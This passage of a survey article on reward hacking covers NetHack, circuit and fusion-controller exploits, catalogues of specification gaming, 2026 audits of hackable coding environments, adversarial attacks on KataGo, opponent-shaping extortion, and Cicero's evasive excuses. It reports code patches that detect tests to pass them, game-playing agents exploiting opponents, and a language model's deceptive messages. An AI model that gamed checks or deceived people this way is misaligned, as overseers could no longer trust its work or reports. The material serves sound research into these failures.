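Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in NetHack to train a second model, which then rewarded the playing agent. They tested the agent on finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. It appeared to succeed in 40 percent of games, far better than earlier methods. But the researchers found that it spent its time on the first level hunting for a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. This made its character hallucinate, and while a character is hallucinating, the game displays each monster as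 a randomly chosen other one, with a new choice at every step. Eventually a monster next to the agent often looked like the Oracle. The success check used only what was on the screen, so it counted this as finding her.

Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding the flaw. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the language model's guidance helped their agent explore better and so reach rarer parts of the game. They did not prove this, but it fits the hide-and-seek results, in which box surfing appeared only after long training in varied arenas.

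The other two cases took place in physical equipment. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and alters the best designs so far, to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. They left out capacitors, the components that normally set the rhythm, to force the algorithm to find an unusual solution. The score rewarded any measurable signal, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and stability.

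One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The scoring software sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signal was steady for that long. Bird and Layzell had not thought of other people's computers as part of the environment, but in practice they were, because they affected the score. The circuit would presumably have stopped working in a room with less radio interference.

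The fusion controller came closest to causing real damage. A tokamak is a machine that confines extremely hot plasma using magnetic coils. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to operate the coils, and it held the plasma stable for two seconds. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, said in a 2023 podcast interview that the network had used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared that something would eventually break and asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it, and the new controller also worked.

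Box surfing would fail outside its simulator, but this strategy worked on a real reactor and was still unacceptable. The network kept the plasma stable without exploiting a bug. The reward didn't include the condition of the machine, probably because any engineer who worked on it would have known to protect it.

### Where the stories come from

Most of these stories are known through three catalogues. One of them, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), collects accounts from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Until then, such stories had mostly circulated by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Contributors described their own experiments and became co-authors. The journal *Artificial Life* published the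 collection in 2020.

Only about half of the categories in "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" concern exploits, namely the two on badly chosen scores and software bugs. The others cover solutions that were better than expected and solutions that resemble those found in nature. One of the bugs decided a tournament in a 1997 university class, where students entered programs that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. An evolved program learned to place a piece absurdly far away. Its opponents tried to expand their stored board to include that piece, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the game.

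Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a public list of examples of specification gaming since April 2018. It started with 30, many from older lists, and anyone can suggest more through an online form. Krakovna leaves out behaviour that is surprising but doesn't game an objective. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had counted around 60.

*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, extends the approach of Lehman and colleagues to the rest of machine learning. Its compilers asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could be seen as unsafe. They posted the call on social media and in their own networks, and approached some researchers directly. They count 16 of their 26 accounts as newly documented and took the other 10 from papers, interviews and posts. Some of the newly documented accounts are new testimony about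 old experiments, including the StarCraft and PAIRED accounts, whose original papers date from 2019 and 2020.

The catalogues overlap in both compilers and cases. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped compile both the 2018 and 2026 collections, and Krakovna also worked on the 2026 one. Well-known cases such as the CoastRunners boat and the robot claw that fooled human judges appear repeatedly, so adding the totals would count some of them twice.

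### What the catalogues can and cannot establish

A single well-documented case proves that a behaviour is possible. The catalogues also show that similar exploits occur with very different algorithms. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and selected them for their average speed over ten seconds. Some evolved into tall, stiff towers that scored well by falling over, because the fall was fast and lasted long enough. Dharna and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning later produced closely related body shapes in another simulator.

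Another of their comparisons is weaker. An evolutionary algorithm made a six-legged robot travel upside down without using its feet, and years later a simulated humanoid trained by other methods slid along on its hips. The sliding surprised the researchers who trained the humanoid, but it was close to what they had asked for. They wanted as wide a range of gaits as possible, including ones where the feet rarely touch the ground, and they had removed the rule that ended a run when the humanoid fell.

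Repairs can provide better evidence about causes. One team wanted networks to learn to tell food from poison, but the successful networks ignored most of what they could sense. The team suspected that the networks were relying on the order of the objects, which always alternated between the two. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem, which supports the team's suspicion. The fusion team's repair provides similar evidence, since a controller without the extra coils still held the plasma. PAIRED has no repair that tests its explanation.

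Fixing one exploit sometimes exposes another. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump, and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some became tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then measured the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures' scores rose almost tenfold, and when he watched them, he saw that they had evolved a heavy head on a long thin pole. As they toppled over, the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

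These cases don't show how often agents exploit their rewards. Estimating that would require knowing how many training runs went well, and a collection of surprises leaves those runs out. The 90 submissions that Lehman and colleagues received can't replace that number, because they were all surprises. From experience rather than a count, Lehman and colleagues think that a mismatch between the intended goal and the score is probably the most common surprise in their field.

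Exploits can also look rarer than they are, because people report only the ones they notice. Krcah noticed the pole because the scores were implausibly good, and the StarCraft team noticed the hand-off because someone watched the battles. An exploit that improves the score slightly and looks unremarkable on screen may never be catalogued.

Details of these cases also change as people retell them. The hide-and-seek accounts differ on how often hiders ran away, and the StarCraft accounts on which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the researchers had patched the shield exploit, whereas Foerster places the simulator exploit in "the first experiments". The lesson is the same either way, but the discrepancy makes it harder to tell whether patching the shield exploit led the agents to break the simulator.

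Press reports in 2023 distorted a story about GPT-4 more seriously, greatly overstating how independently the model had acted. They said it had hired a person on its own initiative to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Dharna and colleagues went back to the evaluators' report and found that a researcher had suggested hiring someone, provided the account and operated the browser. The model did come up with the lie it told the worker, that it had a vision impairment.

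### Audits of training environments

In 2026, several groups began to measure how often they could earn the reward on a fixed set of tasks without doing the work, a rate the catalogues can't provide. Most of these audits cover programming tasks, where a language model writes a *patch* (a change to existing code) and earns the reward if the patch passes automated tests.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. An attacking model tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran each patch that passed alongside the project's own fix, and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on any of the inputs tried. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 tasks (22.4 percent) were hackable. With the stronger Claude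 Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8 percent. One patch applied the fix except when it detected that one of two particular tests was calling it.

A patch can differ from the official fix and still be correct. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2 and 21.8 percent. The attacker also saw the tests and the start of the official fix, which an agent in training normally would not see. Without the official fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0 percent. The tasks were the first 50 in the collection, minus one that didn't run properly, and came from just two projects.

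Rajan also checked whether wrong patches had earned rewards in practice. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B had been trained on recorded solutions that passed their tests. Rajan excluded those that matched the official fix and tested 873 of the rest. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the fix on an input that the bug report described. A language model judged 60 of those 169 to be wrong, or 6.9 percent of the 873. In other model reviews, the figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 percent, and no person checked the labels. One wrong solution detected the random numbers used in the tests and returned the answers from a table in its code.

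*Incident-Arena* (Rajan and Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) also cites results from other audits. The table groups the figures by what the auditors counted, because a hackable task differs from a hacked attempt.

| What the auditors counted | Tasks or attempts | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that can be hacked | 49 from SWE-bench Verified, weaker attacker | 22.4% | Rajan |
| | The same 49, stronger attacker | 57.8% | Rajan |
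| | 100 from SWE-bench Pro V2 | 23% | Rajan |
| | 112 from DeepSWE | 8% | Rajan |
| | 61 from Terminal-Bench-Science | 0% | Rajan |
| | 1,968 tasks carried out in a computer terminal | 16.4% | Rajan, citing another audit |
| Rewarded solutions judged wrong | 873 used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B | 6.9% | Rajan |
| | 485 from a second training set, R2E-Gym | 5.4% | Rajan |
| Attempts that bypassed the check | Attempts at SWE-Marathon tasks | 10.2% | Fu and colleagues, citing another paper |

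Exploitability varies widely, even among similar tasks. SWE-bench Pro V2 still had hackable tasks after its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks. None of the 61 science tasks was exploited, so exploitable checks are common but not inevitable. Tests can also be too strict. An OpenAI audit cited by Rajan found that at least 59.4 percent of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

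Automated repairs run into the same problem Krcah had. Rajan asked a language model to write extra tests to block the incorrect patches, and 61.9 percent of those tests failed on the official fix. Adding them unchecked would have made the tasks reject correct patches.

A model may train on an exploitable task without exploiting it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this with 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They used two small language models and 33 training recipes, which varied the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the learning rate (how much each update changes the model). For each run, they recorded the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

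Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. Models reached it earlier when they made more attempts per problem or moved from easy problems to hard ones. The timing also varied between repeat runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues used five complete runs of a recipe to predict the typical timing in five others, and were off by about 24 percent. They also simulated the training process to search for safer orderings of the problems. With the orderings selected this way, models trained for 96.6 percent longer before hacks made up half of their attempts, even though the problems and loopholes were the same.

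## Experiments in which an agent exploits other agents

An agent can find weaknesses in an opponent by trial and error, just as it can in a simulator. If the opponent has stopped learning, its responses are fixed, so it is part of the environment for an agent training against it. Any behaviour that makes the opponent blunder then earns reward.

Most of these experiments use zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games reward exploitation by design, so an attacker that wins through its opponent's mistakes is doing what its designers intended and isn't hacking its reward. The failure is in the victim's training. Its designers wanted a program that plays well against anyone, but self-play rewarded it for beating copies of itself, which is only a proxy for that goal. These experiments could matter outside games because an agent can learn to steer another decision-maker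 who responds or adapts predictably.

### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that another team had trained to compete one-on-one in MuJoCo, the physics engine used for hide-and-seek. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, and this variety should have made them hard to exploit.

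Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it. The blocker started from scratch and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative otherwise. It had no access to the runner's neural network and could only respond to what the runner did. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many as the runner, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

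The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell and lay in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The blocker won 86 percent of games this way, compared with 47 percent for the original blocker, which fought on its feet.

To find out why this worked, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a constant, typical starting position. The runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The table shows how often each blocker won:

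| Blocker | Runner can see it | Runner can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner could no longer see its opponent, it did worse against the original blocker but became almost unbeatable against the attacker. The attacker had therefore been winning by putting its body into positions that disrupted the runner's policy, rather than by getting in the way.

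Blockers that moved at random or lay limp were also unfamiliar to the runner, but they won less than 1 percent of games, so the attacker had found particular positions that the runner handled badly.

The method had less success in other games. In sumo wrestling, a humanoid that falls over loses at once, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62 and 45 percent of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the attacker then has less influence over what the victim observes, because only 15 numbers describe the attacker's position instead of 24. But four-legged wrestlers are also harder to topple, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference matters.

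Retraining the runner against the attacker reduced the attacker's wins to around 10 percent. But when the researchers trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first had originally, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The retraining apparently removed the first weakness but left the runner open to a more ordinary one.

### Attacks on Go programs

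These robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from too little training. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, is a harder target. Go players capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo learned by self-play, using as much computing as a single V100 graphics chip could do in more than 15,000 days. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

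In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. An attacker could place stones or pass like any player, but it could also query KataGo's network for its response to any position. Attackers started with random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers trained them first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attackers improved.

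The first attacker was trained with 20.4 chip-days of computation, 0.13 percent of the amount used to train KataGo. It took one corner of the board and scattered stones through KataGo's territory elsewhere. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were lost and remove them. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained on, the stones stay on the board, and the territory around them does not count for KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. When the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

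They then attacked the repaired program and found a much deeper weakness. The second attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. Meanwhile, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

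Training this *cyclic attack* took 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. The attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but even with 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. This is good evidence that the attacker wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by being stronger overall.

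Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Without further training, the computer attacker won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, but people have since beaten both with the cyclic attack. An attacker who understands a weakness may therefore not need unlimited access to the particular victim.

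### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the improved program. The retrained attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

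Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on prepared positions, which had continued in the meantime. The second was nine rounds of training in which the researchers alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the latest KataGo. The third was a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble recognizing a ring that covers a large area. The team trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

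All three defended programs lost to newly trained attackers. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. The other figures come from Tseng and colleagues, several of whom worked there.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with prepared positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% |
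| KataGo with prepared positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same two programs | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The separately trained attacker used less than 5 percent as much computing as its victim, but it was almost useless once the victim searched more deeply. Each program in the arms race learned to beat the attackers it had already met, but what it learned didn't carry over reliably to slightly different rings, even though human players find the variations about equally easy to handle.

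Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo unnecessarily gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more.

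The vision transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. Both sides in self-play judge a ring the same way, so if both wrongly think it is safe, neither has a reason to attack it and the training never exposes the mistake. They have not tested this by training an equally strong program without self-play.

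A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers has done better, though on an easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024, presented at a conference in 2025) trained the network on a million games between strong human players, then tested it in 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, from 24 openings in which a ring was already present. The attacker won 23.91 percent, compared with 70.44 percent against a purely convolutional network trained on the same games. The test was easier because the attacker had learned to beat KataGo and had no chance to adapt to the hybrid. KataGo also learned to beat the original attacker but then lost to that attacker's successors, so this result doesn't settle whether the hybrid would withstand a new attack.

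Two events in 2026 show the difference between outplaying a Go program and exploiting one. In July, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. The Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) says that he started each game with a two-stone advantage and that KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. People in the Go world had thought that winning even one game would be a good result for him.

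In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said during a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing as if they didn't know how to play. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his claim that this works even after giving the program nine stones. Pelrine could also give away nine stones and win with the cyclic attack, whereas in ordinary play the best human needed two extra stones to win a match. Ke also said he would have beaten AlphaGo, which defeated him 3–0 in 2017, if he had known the method then. Nobody has tested that, although programs related to AlphaGo have shown the same weakness.

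### Shaping an opponent that learns

Unlike a frozen opponent, one that keeps learning can correct its mistakes, but an attacker may be able to exploit the way it learns. In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses its behaviour partly to influence what its opponent will learn.

Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the StarCraft challenge, and his colleagues introduced a method for this called LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Suppose two agents have policies θ₁ and θ₂, and the first agent's expected return is V₁. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase

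V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

as if the opponent's policy would stay the same. LOLA instead adjusts θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the opponent is about to make to improve its own return. That change depends on θ₁, because what pays for the opponent depends on how the first agent behaves. LOLA can therefore favour behaviour that earns little now but makes the opponent's next update more useful.

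In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard test, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other 0. Two ordinary learners usually end up defecting, because defection scores more in any single round. Two LOLA learners often end up cooperating and punishing defection, because repaying cooperation teaches the other player to cooperate. Shaping an opponent can therefore benefit both players.

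LOLA looks only one update ahead and needs a model of how the opponent learns. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues, including Foerster, removed both restrictions with M-FOS, or Model-Free Opponent Shaping. M-FOS treats the opponent's entire course of learning as one long game, in which each step is a complete match followed by an update to the opponent's policy. The M-FOS agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over all the matches, so it gets credit for early behaviour that makes the opponent easier to profit from later. Against an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, it rediscovered extortion.

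William Press and Freeman Dyson had described extortion mathematically in 2012. They proved that one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. With the payoffs above and an extortion factor of 3, the relationship is

extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1)

The 1 is what each player earns when both always defect. For every point the opponent gains above that level, the extorter gains three.

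One policy that enforces this depends only on the previous round. The extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only the extorter cooperated, 7/26 if only the opponent cooperated, and 0 if both defected. Suppose the opponent always cooperates, and let x be the share of rounds in which the extorter does too. In the long run, x must satisfy

x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x)

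which gives x = 7/11. The players' average scores are then

opponent: (7/11 × 3) + (4/11 × 0) = 21/11, or about 1.91

extorter: (7/11 × 3) + (4/11 × 5) = 41/11, or about 3.73

These agree with Press and Dyson's general formulas, and 30/11 above the baseline is three times 10/11. The same calculation for opponents that cooperate less often shows why an adaptive one gives in:

| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent's score | Extorter's score |
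|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Each increase in cooperation raises the opponent's score, so an opponent that adapts for its own gain ends up always cooperating. It still earns only 1.91 points a round, compared with the 3 it would earn under mutual cooperation.

An opponent that understands the situation can instead refuse to cooperate. This lowers its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extorter's by 2.73, which may persuade an extorter that can also adapt to offer better terms. When Lu and colleagues trained two M-FOS agents together, the agents learned to cooperate. Extortion worked when one agent shaped the other's learning and the other only adapted. M-FOS also had to observe opponents learning from the beginning many times, which is possible with a program but not with a person.

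### Diplomacy against human players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player attacked from several sides rarely survives alone, so everyone needs allies, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise. Researchers at Meta built two programs that play Diplomacy and tested both against people in 2022.

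Diplodocus plays a version of Diplomacy without messages, where players communicate only through their moves. An order to support a neighbour's army, for example, can suggest an alliance. Diplodocus trained by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human play, because an agent trained only against copies of itself can develop habits that make no sense to human allies. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games.

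Some of Diplodocus's moves signalled friendship shortly before an attack. Human experts do this too, and Diplodocus was trained to imitate their games and rewarded for winning. We can't tell from the moves alone whether it had learned that a friendly signal makes a neighbour less wary, or had changed its plans after sending the signal.

Cicero also negotiates in writing. It played 40 online games without revealing that it was a program, and its average score was more than double that of its human opponents. Its designers wanted it to be largely honest. A planning component chose Cicero's moves and predicted the other players' moves. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games then wrote messages to match those moves. Further checks discarded messages that contradicted the plan or would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one that warned a neighbour of an attack.

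These checks allowed Cicero to withhold the truth without lying about its moves. It sometimes fell silent when an honest message would have put it at a disadvantage, then apologised for having missed the other player's message. The reward didn't require an excuse. The language model probably learned to make one from human players, who use it for the same purpose.

Deception is an accepted part of Diplomacy, and Cicero's opponents had chosen to play, so Cicero's success is weaker evidence about everyday settings than experiments that steer people's choices directly. The apology is more informative about the limits of a rule against lying. Cicero's designers tested honesty by checking whether a message matched the planned moves, and an excuse about a missed message doesn't mention any moves.

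## Theory: when a written reward can be trusted

Almost every proxy leaves something out, as Cicero's honesty check did, and designers want to know which omissions are safe. Mathematical work on this question shows when a higher score can come with a worse outcome, and how to reward progress without letting an agent collect reward forever by repeating the same step, but it can't predict what a particular agent will do.

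### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a proxy with a true reward, which captures everything the designers want. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the return it earns on average. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

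J(π′) > J(π) under the proxy

J(π′) < J(π) under the true reward

A proxy reward is *unhackable* if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the agent's proxy score while making the outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The table shows three of the robot's eight possible policies, scored by the true reward and by two proxies that each leave something out.

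| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy paying for the attic | Proxy paying for the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic proxy is hackable. If the robot stops cleaning the bedroom and kitchen and cleans the attic instead, the proxy score rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. The proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms is unhackable across all eight policies. It scores the first two rows equally although the owner prefers the second, but switching to the worse policy doesn't raise the robot's score.

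Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a proxy can safely leave out details if, taken together, they matter less than any single thing it includes. A proxy can also reward unequal things equally, and whether that is safe depends on how unequal they are. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. That proxy is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) than for cleaning the kitchen alone. So a designer needs a fairly good idea of what everything is worth before they can safely simplify a reward.

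### Why most proxies are hackable

The two-room proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average it earns 0.5 from the proxy and 1.5 from the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward doubles to 1, but its true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues studied environments with a finite number of states and actions, where the agent can choose any stochastic policy, meaning one that picks actions with some probability. They proved that in every such environment, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically, or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

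The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum:

J(π) = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later visits discounted. For the cleaning robot, the visits are simply how often it cleans each room. The switch above adds half a visit to the attic and removes one from the kitchen:

proxy: (0.5 × 1) − (1 × 0) = +0.5

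true reward: (0.5 × 1) − (1 × 1) = −0.5

If two rewards weight the visits differently, some trade of this kind will raise one and lower the other. An agent that can adjust its behaviour slightly in any direction can make that trade.

The result still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy value is close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction. A designer therefore can't avoid the result by ignoring bad policies that a competent agent won't use.

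Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward and any finite list of policies, some other reward is unhackable with respect to the first without being trivial or equivalent to it. Unhackable means that switching between policies on the list never raises one reward while lowering the other. Their proof gradually changes the first reward until it would reverse the order of two policies. Just before that, it reaches a reward that ranks the two as equal, so switching between them doesn't change that reward.

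*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this proof. The guarantee fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single straight line. Any reward then rises steadily, falls steadily or stays flat along that line, so two non-trivial rewards must rank the policies either in the same order or in reverse. The exception is rare, and a condition that rules it out repairs the theorem.

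Neither result clearly covers neural networks. A network can usually vary its action probabilities continuously, so its policies aren't limited to a finite list, but it may not be able to represent every possible policy. For infinite sets of policies that don't allow adjustments in every direction, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a useful unhackable proxy exists and one where it doesn't.

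Designers therefore can't make a reward safe just by getting it nearly right. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting which policies the agent can use or how hard it optimizes the proxy. They also suggest using a learned reward only as an aid for training in a controlled setting, and checking the resulting policy before anyone relies on it. They are doubtful about rewards for narrow tasks, because if people's broader values are the true reward, a reward for winning a battle or cleaning a room is almost certainly a hackable proxy for them.

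### How likely and how harmful a hack is

None of these theorems shows how likely a hack is or how bad it would be. The definition counts a reversal even if the true reward falls only slightly, or if training would never reach the policies involved. It also counts excellent policies that score badly. For example, a dishwashing robot could solve climate change instead of washing dishes, and its reward would rank this too low. The reward is therefore hackable, but this isn't a practical concern because the robot won't discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

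Simple policies that are better than their scores are a more realistic concern, because an agent may follow one early in training and lead its designers to trust the proxy too soon.

Some flawed proxies are harmless in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes unhackability as too restrictive and instead uses the standard of whether optimizing a reasonable proxy gives a worse true result than some reference policy. This standard can be met, since *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy under its corrected reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

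### When the simulator is wrong

Skalse and colleagues assume that the environment is correct and the reward may be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers flawed simulators by assuming instead that the reward is correct and the environment may be wrong. It calls a pair of environments exploitable if, under the same reward, one policy is better than another in the first environment but worse in the second. Box surfing is an example because it works in OpenAI's simulator but not in a real yard.

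Over large sets of policies, exploitation is as hard to avoid as hacking. Over finite lists of policies it is harder to avoid, because there is no general guarantee that a useful unexploitable simulator exists. A simulator is harder to adjust than a reward because its probabilities must add up to 1, and changing one of them can affect everything that happens afterwards. A reward can take any value, and changing it has a simple effect on the value of each policy.

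An agent that doesn't look ahead (γ = 0) avoids the problem, because errors about what happens next can't change the ranking of policies. The further ahead the agent plans, the more these errors can matter. The 2026 paper therefore adds a small tolerance to its definition and calculates a planning horizon within which exploitation can't exceed that tolerance.

### Rewarding progress without creating a loop

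Designers can encourage progress by adding a *shaping reward*, F, to the original reward, R. The agent then trains on R + F.

A careless F can create a loop. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a few numbers. Each move costs 1, reaching the goal pays 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one move back earn

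(−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1

so a rider who goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one who arrives.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

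F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a better state and pays when it moves back. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, or if the task continues so long that discounting makes the last term negligible, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This shifts the return of every policy that starts in the same state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

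The StarCraft teams that farmed regrowing shields could collect reward in a loop because the software rewarded damage and subtracted nothing when the damage healed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy's shield breaks after three hits and grows back completely if the team leaves it alone. One reward gives 10 points per hit. The other gives the change in a potential, with γ = 1, where the potential is 10 points for each hit's worth of shield currently missing.

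| Event | Potential afterwards | Paying 10 per hit | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hit | 10 | +10 | +10 |
| Second hit | 20 | +10 | +10 |
| Third hit | 30 | +10 | +10 |
| Shield grows back | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Whole cycle | | **+30** | **0** |

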